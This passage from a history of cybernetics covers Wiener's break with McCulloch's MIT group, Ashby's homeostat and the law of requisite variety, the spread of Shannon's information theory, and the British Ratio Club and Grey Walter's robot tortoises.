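Much of what is known about the move comes from Jerome Lettvin, a psychiatrist turned physiologist who had introduced Pitts to both McCulloch and Wiener. He says in his autobiography, *Jerome Lettvin* (1998), that the laboratory invited him, McCulloch and the physiologist Patrick Wall to join as research staff, without faculty positions. McCulloch gave up a full professorship at Illinois to accept. Pitts, who was already in Boston, joined them in 1951.

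In *Warren and Walter*, an essay on his two friends, Lettvin writes that Jerome Wiesner, the administrator who protected the group, wanted a centre that would create a new science of the brain. He says McCulloch wanted to learn more advanced mathematics from Wiener and to test his ideas against Wiener's criticism.

Pitts had spent several years on the mathematics of large, randomly connected nets, which required the statistical methods that Wiener knew best. In 1951 he proposed cutting the nerve connections to a slab of an animal's cortex while leaving its blood supply intact. He would stimulate one edge through many electrodes, record from the opposite edge, and work out how the output frequencies depended on the input frequencies. Pitts said the result would measure how richly the neurons in the slab were connected. Lettvin thought the experiment technically difficult and the calculation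 a nightmare. But it would have tested a theory of nets on living tissue, which the McCulloch–Pitts paper of 1943 had not attempted.

Wiener and McCulloch still seemed to be on good terms in 1951. *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians* (Husbands and Holland, 2012) reproduces a photograph of them with Ashby and Grey Walter at a congress in Paris that year. Wiener then wrote to MIT, while he and his wife Margaret were staying with Rosenblueth in Mexico City, to end all connection with McCulloch, Pitts and Lettvin.

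Accounts of the break differ in their details. Lettvin describes a registered letter to Wiesner in 1952, while Dyson describes a letter to the president of MIT in 1951. The journalist Amanda Gefter, in an article reprinted in The Open Notebook's *Storygram* (2016), quotes a telegram to Wiesner saying that the connection was "permanently abolished". Wiener may well have sent more than one message. He never told McCulloch the reason for the break.

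### Four explanations

The best-known explanation of the break comes from Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman's 2005 biography, *Dark Hero of the Information Age*. In their account, Margaret Wiener told her husband over dinner in Mexico that several of McCulloch's young men had seduced their daughter Barbara years earlier, when she was a teenager staying at McCulloch's house. Wiener believed it and wrote to MIT without checking. The biographers conclude that the accusation was false. According to Brown's 2006 review of the book in *Physics Today*, they attribute it to Margaret's hatred of McCulloch's drinking, politics and way of life, and to her fear that his company would worsen Wiener's depressions.

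The evidence for this conversation is thin. Rosenblueth, the host, told Lettvin and others about it about ten years later, and Lettvin told the biographers decades after that. Rosenblueth had died in 1970, and Margaret Wiener, who died in 1989, never spoke to the biographers. Dyson finds the case against her convincing on the whole, but points out that it rests on a single informant, who might conceivably have had reasons to invent the story.

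Lettvin was also one of the young men around McCulloch, so he had a stake in the matter, and his memory was not always reliable. *Jerome Y. Lettvin* (Andrew, 2011), an affectionate obituary by a former member of the group, corrects Lettvin's claim that Andrew had opposed animal experiments. Lettvin also remembered the Macy conferences as week-long annual meetings at an inn in Princeton, but they lasted two days and were held almost entirely in New York.

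Two pieces of evidence support the story. Wiener's daughters, who gave the biographers access to the family papers, said their mother had made similar unfounded accusations against them, though they too were estranged from her. Neil Smalheiser had also already attributed the break to an "alleged slander" involving a member of Wiener's family, in a 2000 article on Pitts quoted on Stack Exchange. But Smalheiser had interviewed Pitts's friends, so his account may rest on the same testimony that the biographers later used.

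Quarrels over money and work are a second explanation for the break. Alwis (2023), in *Investigating AI's Challenges in Reasoning and Explanation from a Historical Perspective*, says that Wiener's letter to the president of MIT listed several grievances, including misuse of research funds. If so, this is the only explanation that Wiener wrote down at the time, which gives it some weight. But if he believed the story about his daughter, he might have preferred to complain to his employer about money.

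There was also older friction. Smalheiser reports that Wiener worried about Pitts's slow progress on his doctorate and tried to separate him from Lettvin and their friend Oliver Selfridge, who were always starting scientific and money-making schemes. Pitts once left a manuscript of Wiener's in the cloakroom at Grand Central Station. He gave the ticket to Lettvin, who passed it to Selfridge two weeks later, but by the time anyone traced the case, the station had sent it to Chicago as unclaimed property. Wiener nearly broke with them over it. Lettvin says he took the blame and left MIT before the end of the academic year. This was before he took a job at Rochester in 1947, and by 1950 Wiener was willing to have him back. The lost manuscript gave Wiener reason to be irritated, but it can't have been the immediate cause of the break. A dispute over credit for discoveries is harder to document.

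Scientific disagreement explains the timing of the break even less well. Wiener worked mainly with continuous quantities, while McCulloch was committed to neurons that either fire or do not. But that difference went back to 1943, and Wiener had invited McCulloch anyway. Pitts had been moving towards Wiener's kind of problem since 1944. Lettvin dates McCulloch's loss of interest in continuous processes from 1952, so the break may have caused it.

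Wiener's temperament helps to explain why he acted at once and never relented. His father had taught him at home and flown into a rage at his mathematical mistakes, and throughout his life he had violent mood swings, with depressions lasting months. Dyson thinks a modern psychiatrist would probably have called him manic-depressive. But his temperament doesn't explain why he turned on these men in particular, when he had stayed on good terms with von Neumann despite a serious disagreement about military work.

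The family accusation remains the most likely trigger, because it explains why the break was sudden, why it extended to the whole group and why Wiener kept silent about the reason. The exact words spoken in Mexico City probably can't be recovered.

### Pitts and McCulloch afterwards

Pitts suffered most from the break. He had run away from his family at fifteen, and Lettvin says Wiener had become the father he never had. He gradually withdrew from his friends, drank heavily and experimented on himself with drugs he made in the laboratory. He destroyed his unfinished thesis, hundreds of pages on three-dimensional nets. By Lettvin's account, MIT offered him a doctorate and later a faculty position if he would only sign his name, and he refused both times. The short biography *Walter Pitts* records that he died on 14 May 1969 of bleeding from swollen veins in the oesophagus.

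Lettvin, who knew Pitts better than anyone, attributes Pitts's decline to the break. But Pitts had been working on his thesis for at least five years when Wiener left, and Gefter describes a depression that he had struggled with for years. He also did not stop working at once. He planned the measurements for a 1955 study of the spinal cord, started a doctoral student, Robert Gesteland, on the physiology of smell, and co-authored *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* in 1959.

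For that paper, Lettvin and the biologist Humberto Maturana recorded from single fibres in a frog's optic nerve. Some fibres did not respond when the experimenters switched a light on or off, but fired when a small object moved in front of the eye. The eye was sorting the image before the brain received it. Gefter quotes Lettvin as saying that this disappointed Pitts too, because it meant logic played a smaller part in the nervous system than he had expected.

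The loss of the thesis hurt cybernetics as well as Pitts. The papers of 1943 had left the field with two methods. A theory of random nets might have united the two by applying Wiener's statistics to McCulloch's neurons, though nobody can say whether the thesis was any good. Pitts would also have been the first person to earn a doctorate in cybernetics under one of its founders.

McCulloch's group did well without Wiener. The 1955 study found that a burst of impulses entering the spinal cord through one nerve root could partly block a burst arriving through a neighbouring root about ten milliseconds later. Cowan, a later colleague, describes it as part of an effort to build a theory of the synapse on simple electrical principles. Lettvin says the laboratory had six or seven graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at its peak. In *Rebel Genius*, her biography of McCulloch, Abraham argues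 that MIT's open, multidisciplinary culture turned him into something closer to an engineer. He worked with new students on perception and on how living systems stay reliable, and promoted cybernetics to varied audiences.

Lettvin is less cheerful about the change. He remembers McCulloch giving up experiments almost entirely and spending whole nights on new systems of logic, without Wiener there to criticize them.

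### What Wiener could have changed

Brown reports the biographers' view that the break doomed cybernetics as a unified field. If they are right, the group at MIT must have had a good chance of becoming permanent with Wiener in it.

McCulloch's group at MIT had enough money in the 1950s. Michael Arbib, who worked for McCulloch as a research assistant, recalled that the Navy and other agencies gave MIT a great deal, and that McCulloch had plenty to support bright students. Lettvin had equipped his previous laboratory, at a state hospital in Illinois, with $5,000 from the Office of Naval Research, which von Neumann had helped him obtain. Wiener could have added little to the group's funding, since he would not apply to the same funders.

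The group had no posts or degrees of its own from the start. MIT hired McCulloch without a professorship while Wiener was still his chief supporter, so there was no chair for a successor to fill. Students had to satisfy the existing departments. Lettvin tells of a young mathematician, Rusty Bobrow, who wanted to write his thesis on how a branching nerve fibre might decode the intervals between impulses. The mathematics department rejected the project because its outcome was too uncertain, and Bobrow left. Two decades later another student took up the same problem in a different form and earned a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science.

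Wiener might have made a difference here. He was a famous professor of mathematics at MIT, which had already tailored a doctorate to Pitts, who had never finished high school. With Wiener's help, McCulloch might have won similar treatment for others, and perhaps a permanent appointment or two. But this would have taken years of committee work, and Wiener distrusted administrators and travelled constantly, partly because his depressions were worse at home.

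Dyson's review also gives a reason for the field's decline that does not depend on the quarrel. Wiener wrote and lectured almost entirely about continuous processes, while Shannon's digital theory was easier to apply and suited the computers that engineers were starting to build. Those engineers would probably have learned Shannon's theory whatever happened in Mexico City.

If Wiener had stayed, Pitts might have finished his thesis and McCulloch would have had better mathematical advice. But a lasting institute needed someone to ask MIT for professorships and take responsibility for a budget, and Wiener had ruled out military money, the largest source of funds, in 1947, well before the quarrel. His objections to military money had some basis. By the mid-1960s Lettvin's laboratory was short of money for equipment, and he and a colleague, Brad Howland, designed a device to protect bookmakers'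 telephones from wiretaps, which they hoped to sell for $10,000. As Lettvin tells it, two colonels arrived the day before the sale, stamped the design top secret and forbade the sale.

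## The claim to be a universal science

A university that wanted to give cybernetics a home after the break at MIT would also have had to decide what the subject covered, and its founders thought it covered nearly everything. McCulloch told the last Macy meeting in 1953 that Wiener and his friends had shown how feedback applied to all goal-directed activity "from steam engines to human societies". Cyberneticians hoped to describe cells, brains, machines and societies in one vocabulary of feedback, information and control. Their critics thought this vocabulary was too general to explain any of these things. McCulloch himself said in his 1953 address that the Macy group's members stood convicted in their own eyes of "gross ignorance and worse, of theoretical incompetence".

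### The craze after Wiener's book

*Cybernetics* sold more than 22,000 copies by the end of 1949, although much of it is mathematics. The historian Ronald Kline attributes some of these sales to what he calls the "Hawking effect", after Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time*, which many more people bought than read. Stephan's review of Kline's book *The Cybernetics Moment, Or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age* describes how Time and other popular media played on fears of "electronic brains" and lost jobs. Kline thinks the word "cybernetics" caught on partly because it gave people a name for technology that intimidated them.

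Science fiction writers took up the subject too. According to Swann's *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution*, another review of Kline, Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* and Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* both drew on cybernetics, and advertisements placed such authors alongside Wiener. Wiener complained that much of the public had treated a serious contribution to science as "science fiction and as sensationalism". L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, was another admirer. Wiener's lawyer demanded that Hubbard's Dianetics Foundation remove Wiener from its list of associate members and stop using his name. Shannon, by contrast, thought highly of Hubbard and put him in touch with McCulloch.

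The craze also brought in money. Stephan infers from Kline's evidence that funders in the 1950s favoured proposals that mentioned cybernetics. But they supported projects in many existing disciplines, so a psychologist could use the word to win a grant and remain a psychologist. The publicity also made some scientists wary. *Kline, Ronald R, The Cybernetics Moment*, from the British Society for Literature and Science, reports that many mathematicians and physical scientists of the first generation responded to the looser uses of cybernetics with "boundary work", or efforts to separate sound research from the rest. *The Cybernetics Moment by Ronald R. Kline*, from the Los Angeles Review of Books, adds that cybernetics' link with science fiction hurt its academic standing.

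### How cyberneticians argued for universality

In *How to Be Universal*, Bowker (1993) examined the rhetoric of cyberneticians between 1943 and 1970 and found that they claimed, to varying degrees, to be producing a new universal science. They used this claim to draw practical conclusions about how the sciences should relate to one another. According to Pangaro and Temizel (2022) in *Awakening Cybernetics*, Bowker found that cyberneticians supported the claim by reinterpreting human history, offering a universal language for every science, and proposing a different division of scientific labour.

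The founders' books contain examples of each. Wiener held that the nineteenth-century industrial revolution rested on transmitting energy and the twentieth-century one on transmitting information, which made cybernetics the science of its age. Feedback and information supplied the universal language. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) shows the division of labour. Its preface addresses physiologists, psychologists and sociologists who wanted to apply the subject's methods, all of whom Ashby classed as workers in the biological sciences. Here the cybernetician provides a general method and the specialist provides the facts. A physiologist might welcome the help but would have no reason to leave physiology for cybernetics.

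Bowker called all this "imperialist rhetoric". Paul Pangaro, president of the American Society for Cybernetics, and the architect Ensar Temizel reply that the phrase oversimplifies a varied field and leaves out the ethics and theory of knowledge of second-order cybernetics. They defend the philosophical cybernetics of the 1970s better than they defend the earlier work, but Bowker's study stops at 1970. Still, Bowker's analysis doesn't settle whether the universal claims had any content, because people can advertise a true theory noisily too. Ashby's work is a better test because he stated his claims more exactly than most of his colleagues.

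### Ashby's homeostat

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) set out to explain how the nervous system can produce adaptive behaviour if it is a machine. A machine's construction determines what it does, yet an animal can cope with surroundings that nobody foresaw. Ashby's answer was a machine that changes its own construction when things go wrong. According to *Working Models and the Synthetic Method* (Asaro, 2006), Ashby began designing it in 1946 and first demonstrated it in public in 1948. He called it the homeostat and built it from war-surplus parts as four connected units. Each unit had a magnetic needle on top that could swing to either side of a central position.

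1. Each unit sends the other three a current proportional to its needle's distance from the centre.
2. The three currents arriving at a unit push its needle to one side or the other. Electrical settings determine the direction and strength of each push.
3. Because every needle affects the others, the units form feedback loops. Under some settings the needles return to the centre after a disturbance, and under others they swing away from it.
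4. If a needle reaches 45 degrees from the centre, a relay moves a rotary switch to its next position and so changes the settings. Each switch has 25 positions, with values that Ashby took from a published table of random numbers.
5. The switches go on changing until the needles stay near the centre. The relays then stop, and the machine keeps the settings that worked.

Four switches with 25 positions each give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. Ashby called such a system ultrastable. An ordinary controller that corrects by two and a half times the error moves further from its target at every step. A homeostat with the same fault would in effect keep switching to other multiples until one worked, and its designer would not need to know which one.

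Ashby let some of the units represent an animal and the rest its environment. The limits on the needles represented the limits within which an animal must keep variables such as its temperature. Visitors could reverse a connection or rewire the units, and the needles would swing wildly but usually settle again. This made the homeostat more than a vague analogy. Venturelli (2016) regards it as an existence proof, a physical demonstration that a machine can adapt.

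### Bigelow's objection

Ashby presented the homeostat at the ninth Macy conference on 20 March 1952. He began with an engineer at a ship's control panel, who has to keep a row of needles within proper limits. He said an organism has to keep its essential variables within limits in the same way, so the problem was "uniform between the inanimate and the animate".

Bigelow, the engineer who had worked with Wiener on the gun predictor, said that the homeostat "may be a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knows what". He also asked why a machine that finds an equilibrium by chance should count as having learned anything. Ashby answered that an animal that has learned something behaves differently afterwards, and that the homeostat did too. Bigelow replied that by that standard a box with a ball bearing inside and a hole in the bottom would learn too, since the bearing falls out if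 someone keeps banging the box. Pitts said that the homeostat was "a bit better than that". McCulloch then got Bigelow to agree that Shannon's mechanical mouse, which could learn one maze at a time, was a learning device, and argued that the homeostat learned in the same sense.

The Yale zoologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson doubted that an ant looking for sugar searches in anything like the way Ashby's homeostat does. Henry Quastler, a physician, suggested that random search could not be the only way an organism finds a favourable condition, but Ashby said he knew of no other.

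Venturelli describes the reception of Ashby's presentation as very sceptical and, following Dupuy, includes Pitts among those who were sarcastic about random search. In the transcript, however, Pitts defended Ashby on learning, and Ashby called the presentation "highly successful" in his diary.

The ball bearing was a poor comparison, because the homeostat recovers from further disturbances after it has found a solution. But Bigelow was right that Ashby's definition of learning admitted almost any lasting change. His question about what the machine was a replica of also had no good answer. Ashby didn't identify the cells that act as the rotary switches, or predict how many random trials a real animal would need. When Wiener and Rosenblueth applied the theory of servomechanisms to a cat's muscle, they at least calculated a rate they could compare with the animal's.

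Asaro defends the homeostat as a working model that connected theories of neurons with theories of behaviour. Ashby wrote in 1972 that "the first virtue of a model is to be useful". He thought a wax cast, a vibrating jelly, a biochemical soup and a programmed computer could each be a justifiable model of a cat's brain, depending on the purpose. This position is sensible, but accepting it means conceding a good deal to Bigelow, because the homeostat's value then depends on what researchers could do with it next.

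Ashby's next step went badly. Random search becomes very slow when many parts must all be right at once. Suppose one setting in five suits any unit. If the units can adapt separately and keep what they have found, each needs five trials on average. If they must all succeed together, four units need an average of 5⁴ = 625 trials, and ten units need nearly ten million. Ashby planned a more complex machine, the Dispersive And Multi-stable System (DAMS), in which some parts could keep their adaptations while others went on searching. He could not find a satisfactory design, and resolved in his notebook to "throw the design to the winds, join all at random, and trust". He watched the machine for two years and never saw it settle into an intelligible pattern.

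### The law of requisite variety

Ashby's most general result, the law of requisite variety, limits what any regulator can achieve. The online discussion *Cybernetics • Requisite Variety* reproduces a passage from his 1956 book that presents regulation as a game. One player, D (for disturbance), chooses a number. The other, R (for regulator), sees the number and answers with a Greek letter, and a table gives the outcome. In one of Ashby's tables, R can force the outcome "a" whatever D chooses. The law covers the tables in which R has too few answers to do this.

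Suppose the weather would leave a greenhouse 1 to 9 degrees too warm, in whole degrees, and its cooler can remove 0, 3 or 6 degrees. At any one cooler setting, the nine possible excesses produce nine different temperatures. The best a gardener can do is remove nothing when the excess is 1 to 3 degrees, 3 degrees when it is 4 to 6, and 6 degrees when it is 7 to 9. The greenhouse then ends up 1, 2 or 3 degrees too warm, which reduces the nine possible outcomes to three.

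No policy could reduce the number of outcomes below three. With nine disturbances and three responses, the gardener must use the same response for at least three of the disturbances. Each response turns different disturbances into different outcomes, so those disturbances produce at least three outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

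Ashby called the number of distinct possibilities "variety" and often measured it by its logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction. In the greenhouse, log₂ 9 − log₂ 3 = log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which is three outcomes. Ashby's principle that "only variety can destroy variety" means here that the gardener would need nine cooler settings to hold the greenhouse at exactly one temperature.

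Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* adds a term for buffering, the passive reduction of disturbances before the regulator acts:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties of the outcomes, disturbances and responses, measured logarithmically, and K is the reduction due to buffering. If thick walls reduced the nine kinds of weather to three inside the greenhouse, K would be 1.58 bits and the lower limit on V(E) would fall to zero. Three well-chosen settings of the cooler could then hold the greenhouse at a single temperature.

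*W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an online notebook on his work, calls the law "a very simple theorem of information theory, but one with truly profound consequences". The proof relies only on counting, so the law has the universality cyberneticians wanted and holds for cells and thermostats alike. But it gives only the minimum number of responses a regulator needs. A regulator with enough responses can still fail if they are the wrong ones, or if it can't detect which disturbance has occurred.

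### Applying the law to a firm or a state

A firm can handle many kinds of problem with one procedure, although a manager might conclude from the law that it needs a separate procedure for each. A shop that refunds every dissatisfied customer, for example, uses one response for a thousand different complaints and gets much the same result each time. The law assumes that one response to different disturbances leads to different outcomes, and the refund policy breaks that assumption. A defender of the law could count the policy as buffering and increase K. But if people may treat every exception this way, the inequality can never fail, and the manager can't use it as a guide.

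Disturbances are also harder to count outside the greenhouse. A drought could count as one disturbance to a state, or as a separate one in every district. The variety a government needs depends on this choice, and the theorem doesn't specify how to make it. Disturbances may also multiply in response to the regulator, as when taxpayers study each new rule to find a way around it.

The goal causes even more trouble. In a later paper, Conant and Ashby illustrated regulation with a hunter shooting at a passing pheasant. The disturbances include the wind, the light and the bird's angle of approach, and a good outcome is a hit. They wrote that this way of formulating regulation had survived twenty years of scrutiny and covered the great majority of accepted cases. It fits the hunter because everyone knows what counts as a hit, but citizens disagree about what their state should achieve, and Ashby's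 law applies only after somebody has settled that question.

The law can still show that a plan is impossible. If nine faults in a product need nine different repairs, a help desk with three scripts can't fix them all. But most managers could work this out without cybernetics, and when the answer isn't obvious, they usually lack the numbers to apply the law. Critics of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's general systems theory raised much the same objection.

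### Warnings from engineers and biologists

Wiener doubted that social statistics could support his mathematics, but he wrote to the political scientist Karl Deutsch that social systems and machines followed the "same grammar", although communication in societies was more complex. According to the review in Issues in Science and Technology, Wiener bluntly dismissed the economic work of Herbert Simon and Charles Holt in a 1954 letter to them. Swann thinks he objected to using his mathematics in social science, but not to using cybernetic principles. This distinction was reasonable, but without the mathematics, social scientists who described an election as feedback had no obvious way to find out whether they were wrong.

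Grey Walter, who studied the brain's electrical activity and built cybernetic robots, complained that cybernetic theorems had rarely "predicted a novel effect or explained a mysterious one". Swann reports that Walter and Mead both saw cybernetics losing credibility as a quantitative science. Walter's complaint is a little unfair to Wiener and Rosenblueth's cat experiments, but it fits the homeostat well.

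Information theory had its own craze. In 1955 Louis de Rosa, chairman of the Professional Group on Information Theory at the Institute of Radio Engineers, asked in an editorial whether members should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics or concentrate on communication by radio and wire. Shannon replied in 1956 with "The Bandwagon", an essay of fewer than 600 words. Noll, in *Claude E. Shannon*, quotes Shannon's warning that information theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". Shannon thought that people had sold, "if not oversold", the theory, and that it was not necessarily relevant to psychology, economics and other social sciences. He expected some of its concepts to prove useful in other fields, but only after slow work with hypotheses and experiments.

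His colleague John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, later gave an example of what happened when people skipped that work. In 1950 and 1951 Homer Jacobson estimated the information capacity of the human ear at about 50,000 bits a second and that of the eye at about 4.3 million. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, found both figures unreasonably high. He objected that Shannon's theory is about choosing an efficient code for a known source of messages, whereas in an animal the code is already fixed and nobody knew the details of the source or the destination.

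### What information theory had

Defenders of cybernetics can reply that a shared formal structure is real knowledge. An engineer who knows that a feedback loop oscillates when its correction is too strong knows something about every such loop, whether it is made of valves or nerves. Information theory is also extremely general. Shannon remarked late in life that it made no difference to his theory whether the bits were part of the Bible or recorded the toss of a coin. Information theory still became a lasting specialty, so generality cannot be the reason cybernetics did not.

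It wasn't that Shannon had a formula Wiener lacked. By Wiener's measure, a single number received with noise carries ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits about the message, where P is the average power of the signal and N that of the noise. A channel with a bandwidth of W cycles a second can carry 2W independent numbers a second, so multiplying the two gives Shannon's formula for its capacity:

C = W log₂(1 + P/N)

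A telephone line has a capacity of about 30,000 bits a second if its bandwidth is 3,000 cycles a second and its signal is a thousand times stronger than the noise. Pierce acknowledges that Wiener derived this result independently.

Shannon added a theorem about coding. Some errors are unavoidable if a source produces information faster than the channel's capacity. Below that rate, a suitable code can make errors as rare as the engineer likes, though this requires complicated encoding and a long delay. Before 1948 most engineers had no reason to expect this. An engineer could also measure the bandwidth, the signal and the noise to find out how far an existing system fell short of its channel's capacity.

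The theorem also gave other researchers problems to work on. Shannon had shown that good codes exist but had not given a practical way to construct them. Richard Hamming and Marcel Golay published early error-correcting codes, and Stephen Rice showed in 1950 that the probability of error could fall exponentially as codes grew longer. From 1953 mathematicians such as Brockway McMillan and Aleksandr Khinchin worked on more rigorous proofs. A student could take up one of these problems, and an examiner could check the answer. Ashby's law also sets a limit, but it raised no comparable set of open problems, and outside engineering few people could measure the quantities in it.

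Pierce was a friend of Shannon's and not a neutral judge. He dismisses almost all of Wiener's book as irrelevant to information theory, and repeats a rumour that Wiener never really found out what Shannon had done. He also writes that engineers had hoped to get useful answers by applying the mathematics mechanically, but that this usually failed on serious problems. Hamming came to error-correcting codes because relay computers made mistakes, not through information theory. In 1973 Pierce still thought such codes most useful in rare cases, such as signals from the Mariner spacecraft. Information theory was therefore an established specialty well before its largest practical successes, so its usefulness can't fully explain how it became one.

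Information theory also fit within an existing profession. Telephone companies and the armed forces already employed communication engineers, and de Rosa's group gave them a professional body and a journal, so they could follow Shannon's advice to keep to their own subject. The equivalent subject for cybernetics was the mathematics of feedback, but control engineers were already working on that. Stephan notes that after the 1950s engineers and computer scientists kept developing feedback control and information theory for increasingly complex systems, but largely stopped calling the work cybernetics.

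## British cybernetics outside the universities

The best-known British cyberneticians had to improvise their careers, unlike the communication engineers who took up Shannon's theory. Grey Walter and Ashby worked in medical institutions, Gordon Pask ran a small research company, and Stafford Beer managed and advised businesses. They built some of the most original machines in the field, but trained few people who could earn a living from cybernetics. Walter and Ashby also belonged to the Ratio Club, a London dining club in which about half the members held university posts. Those members could have pressed for a department or degree in cybernetics, but did not.

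### The Ratio Club

John Bates, a neurologist at the National Hospital for Nervous Diseases in London, thought of the club in July 1949, during a Cambridge symposium on animal behaviour. *The Ratio Club* (Husbands and Holland, 2008) reproduces the letter in which he proposed it to Walter. Bates wanted a closed membership, a simple meal for about five shillings and a speaker who had hardly prepared. He said he knew some 15 people "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". There was some truth in this, since many British biologists had worked on radar during the war, where they learned electronics and how to pick out a signal from noise. Ashby had published a theory of adaptation as a kind of equilibrium in 1940, three years before Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's paper on purposeful behaviour.

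Bates barred professors because he thought they would inhibit discussion, and any member who became one was supposed to resign. Ashby, then in his mid-forties, wrote in his journal that the club took only young people and that he didn't know how he had got in.

The club eventually had 21 members. Judging by the short biographies that Husbands and Holland give, ten worked at universities when they joined, eight in hospitals or medical institutes, and three for the government. Most studied the brain. Alan Turing joined after the first meeting, when John Pringle, a Cambridge zoologist, suggested adding a mathematician or two to keep the biologists in order. The club had no sociologists, which probably spared it some of the arguments that had divided the Macy conferences.

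Bates's notes for the first meeting include the words "No Craik", underlined three times. Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, had argued in 1943 that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and tests actions on them before acting. He died in a traffic accident in 1945, aged 31, and British cybernetics lost a leader who had recently become the first director of the Medical Research Council's publicly funded Applied Psychology Unit.

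The members first met on 14 September 1949 in a basement room at Bates's hospital. McCulloch gave the opening talk and disappointed nearly everyone. Bates complained that McCulloch had "chunks of his purple stuff stored parrot-wise", though the members later came to appreciate his style. Over the next few months each member introduced his own work, in an order Bates took from a table of random numbers. After that, a meeting usually consisted of one or two talks, a meal, beer and a long argument. Ashby circulated a list of 28 topics, which included optical illusions, noise in the brain, extrasensory perception and a cybernetic reorganization of the Civil Service. An earlier version also included the effect of alcohol on control and communication.

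### What the members gained

Horace Barlow was a doctoral student in physiology at Cambridge when Bates invited him to join the club and sent him Shannon's papers, which were hard to find in Britain. Philip Woodward, a mathematician at the government's radar establishment in Malvern, then taught the club information theory. Barlow used it to think about vision. In a 1953 paper on the frog's retina, he suggested that some of its cells act as fly detectors, six years before Lettvin, Pitts and their colleagues published their study of the frog's eye. He later proposed that the nervous system recodes sensory messages to remove redundancy, so that it doesn't transmit what it could already infer. As more measurements came in, he found this idea hard to sustain and argued instead that the brain uses redundancy. He told Husbands and Holland that he saw much of his later work "as flowing from those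 evening meetings".

Club members also corrected one another. In 1950 Ashby tried to work out how much information an animal's genes must contain to specify the animal. Thomas Gold, who was then working on hearing and later became a leading astrophysicist, replied that a single bit could trigger the production of something extremely complicated if the machinery to produce it already existed. Ashby recorded the objection in his journal. He had worked on his theories alone for years, and in the club he found critics who understood them.

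The club kept no detailed record of its discussions. *The origins of British cybernetics* (Holland and Husbands, 2011) says the club influenced science through its members' careers, whereas the later Macy conferences spread ideas through published transcripts. Members wrote 14 of the 22 full papers in the first issue of what is now *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory*, in 1953, though this was not a typical sample because the issue printed the proceedings of a London symposium. The issue also helped to establish information theory as a specialty, but this did not help to secure posts in cybernetics.

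Most of the evidence for the club's importance comes from members who went on to successful careers and remembered it fondly. In *A serendipity of mavericks*, an Oxford thesis on cybernetics in post-war Britain, Williams (2024) argues that the club was the most visible part of the British movement but not the most significant.

### Why the club stopped

By December 1951, at least half the members had missed each of the previous three meetings. Woodward had to use his annual leave to attend, and Walter had trouble paying for the journey from Bristol. Bates and the members agreed to meet six or seven times a year, hear two papers in an evening and hold some meetings outside London. This kept the club going for a few more years. Members had also suggested writing a book together "on the lines of 'Cybernetics', but somewhat tidier", but never wrote it.

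Ashby wanted to turn the club into a formal scientific society with more open membership, and suggested calling it the Biophysical Society or the Cybernetics Society. Other members resisted. When he proposed admitting J. Z. Young, a professor of anatomy at University College London, D. A. Sholl, who worked in Young's department, protested to Bates. Sholl valued the club because "questions of academic status do not arise" there. His objection was reasonable, since with Young in the club he would have had to argue freely with his own head of department. But Ashby, who worked at a psychiatric hospital, had more to gain from a society than Sholl, who already had a university job.

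The club met only three times in 1954 and twice in 1955. Nine members came to a reunion in November 1958, but Ashby and one other member told Bates they weren't interested. The nine suggested some younger recruits, including the psychologist Richard Gregory, but the club never met again.

Husbands and Holland think the Ratio Club stopped because it had served its purposes. They also mention busier careers, growing families, Turing's death in 1954 and the loss of excitement once cybernetics had become respectable. Twelve of the 21 members became professors, in subjects from zoology to astronomy, but none took a chair in cybernetics in Britain. Of the three who had been doctoral students in 1949, Horace Barlow became a professor of physiology, John Westcott became a professor of control systems, and Donald MacKay founded a department of communication and neuroscience at Keele University.

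Unlike the Macy conferences, the Ratio Club had several young researchers, but it didn't produce a second generation of cyberneticians either. Its members were rewarded in existing subjects for using cybernetic ideas, so they had little reason to demand a new subject. MacKay's department was close to being a cybernetics department, but it had a different name.

### Walter and Ashby

Grey Walter worked at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, where he was a leading researcher in electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Between Easter 1948 and Christmas 1949 he built two small robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. Each had three wheels, a light sensor, a touch-sensitive shell, two motors and two artificial neurons. Walter used two neurons because a single on–off element has only two modes, whereas two interacting elements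 have, by his count, seven.

One motor drove the tortoise forward, and the other turned the steering wheel and the eye together. In the dark the eye kept turning, so the tortoise wandered around the room. A moderate light stopped the turning and the tortoise moved towards it, but bright lights drove the tortoise away. It could also work its way around obstacles and, when its battery ran low, return to a hutch to recharge.

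Walter had also fitted a pilot lamp that went out whenever the eye fixed on a light. One evening a tortoise came to a mirror in his hall and responded to the reflection of its own lamp. This response switched the lamp off, which ended the response and switched the lamp back on. As the cycle repeated, the tortoise jigged and squeaked in front of the glass. Walter remarked that in an animal people might accept this as evidence of some self-awareness. He meant that anyone who wanted "self-awareness" to mean more than this would have to define it more precisely. He had not foreseen the behavior, and he took it as an argument for building models instead of only thinking about them.

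The tortoises appeared in newsreels and on television, and three went on display at the 1951 Festival of Britain. But Walter's assistants had jobs in brain research. Harold Shipton, a former farm labourer whom the air force had trained in radar, came to the Burden to find out why Walter was buying so much surplus military equipment. He stayed, and later worked on medical electronics as a professor in St. Louis. In an essay of the early 1960s (republished on libcom.org in 2017), Walter wrote that "it is still impossible to be a professional cybernetician". He blamed universities, where a student could hardly combine physics, mathematics, biology and sociology in one honours degree. He thought this made the subject fresh and enthusiastic, and sometimes irresponsible. He also expected the technical institutes to produce a generation of professionals soon.

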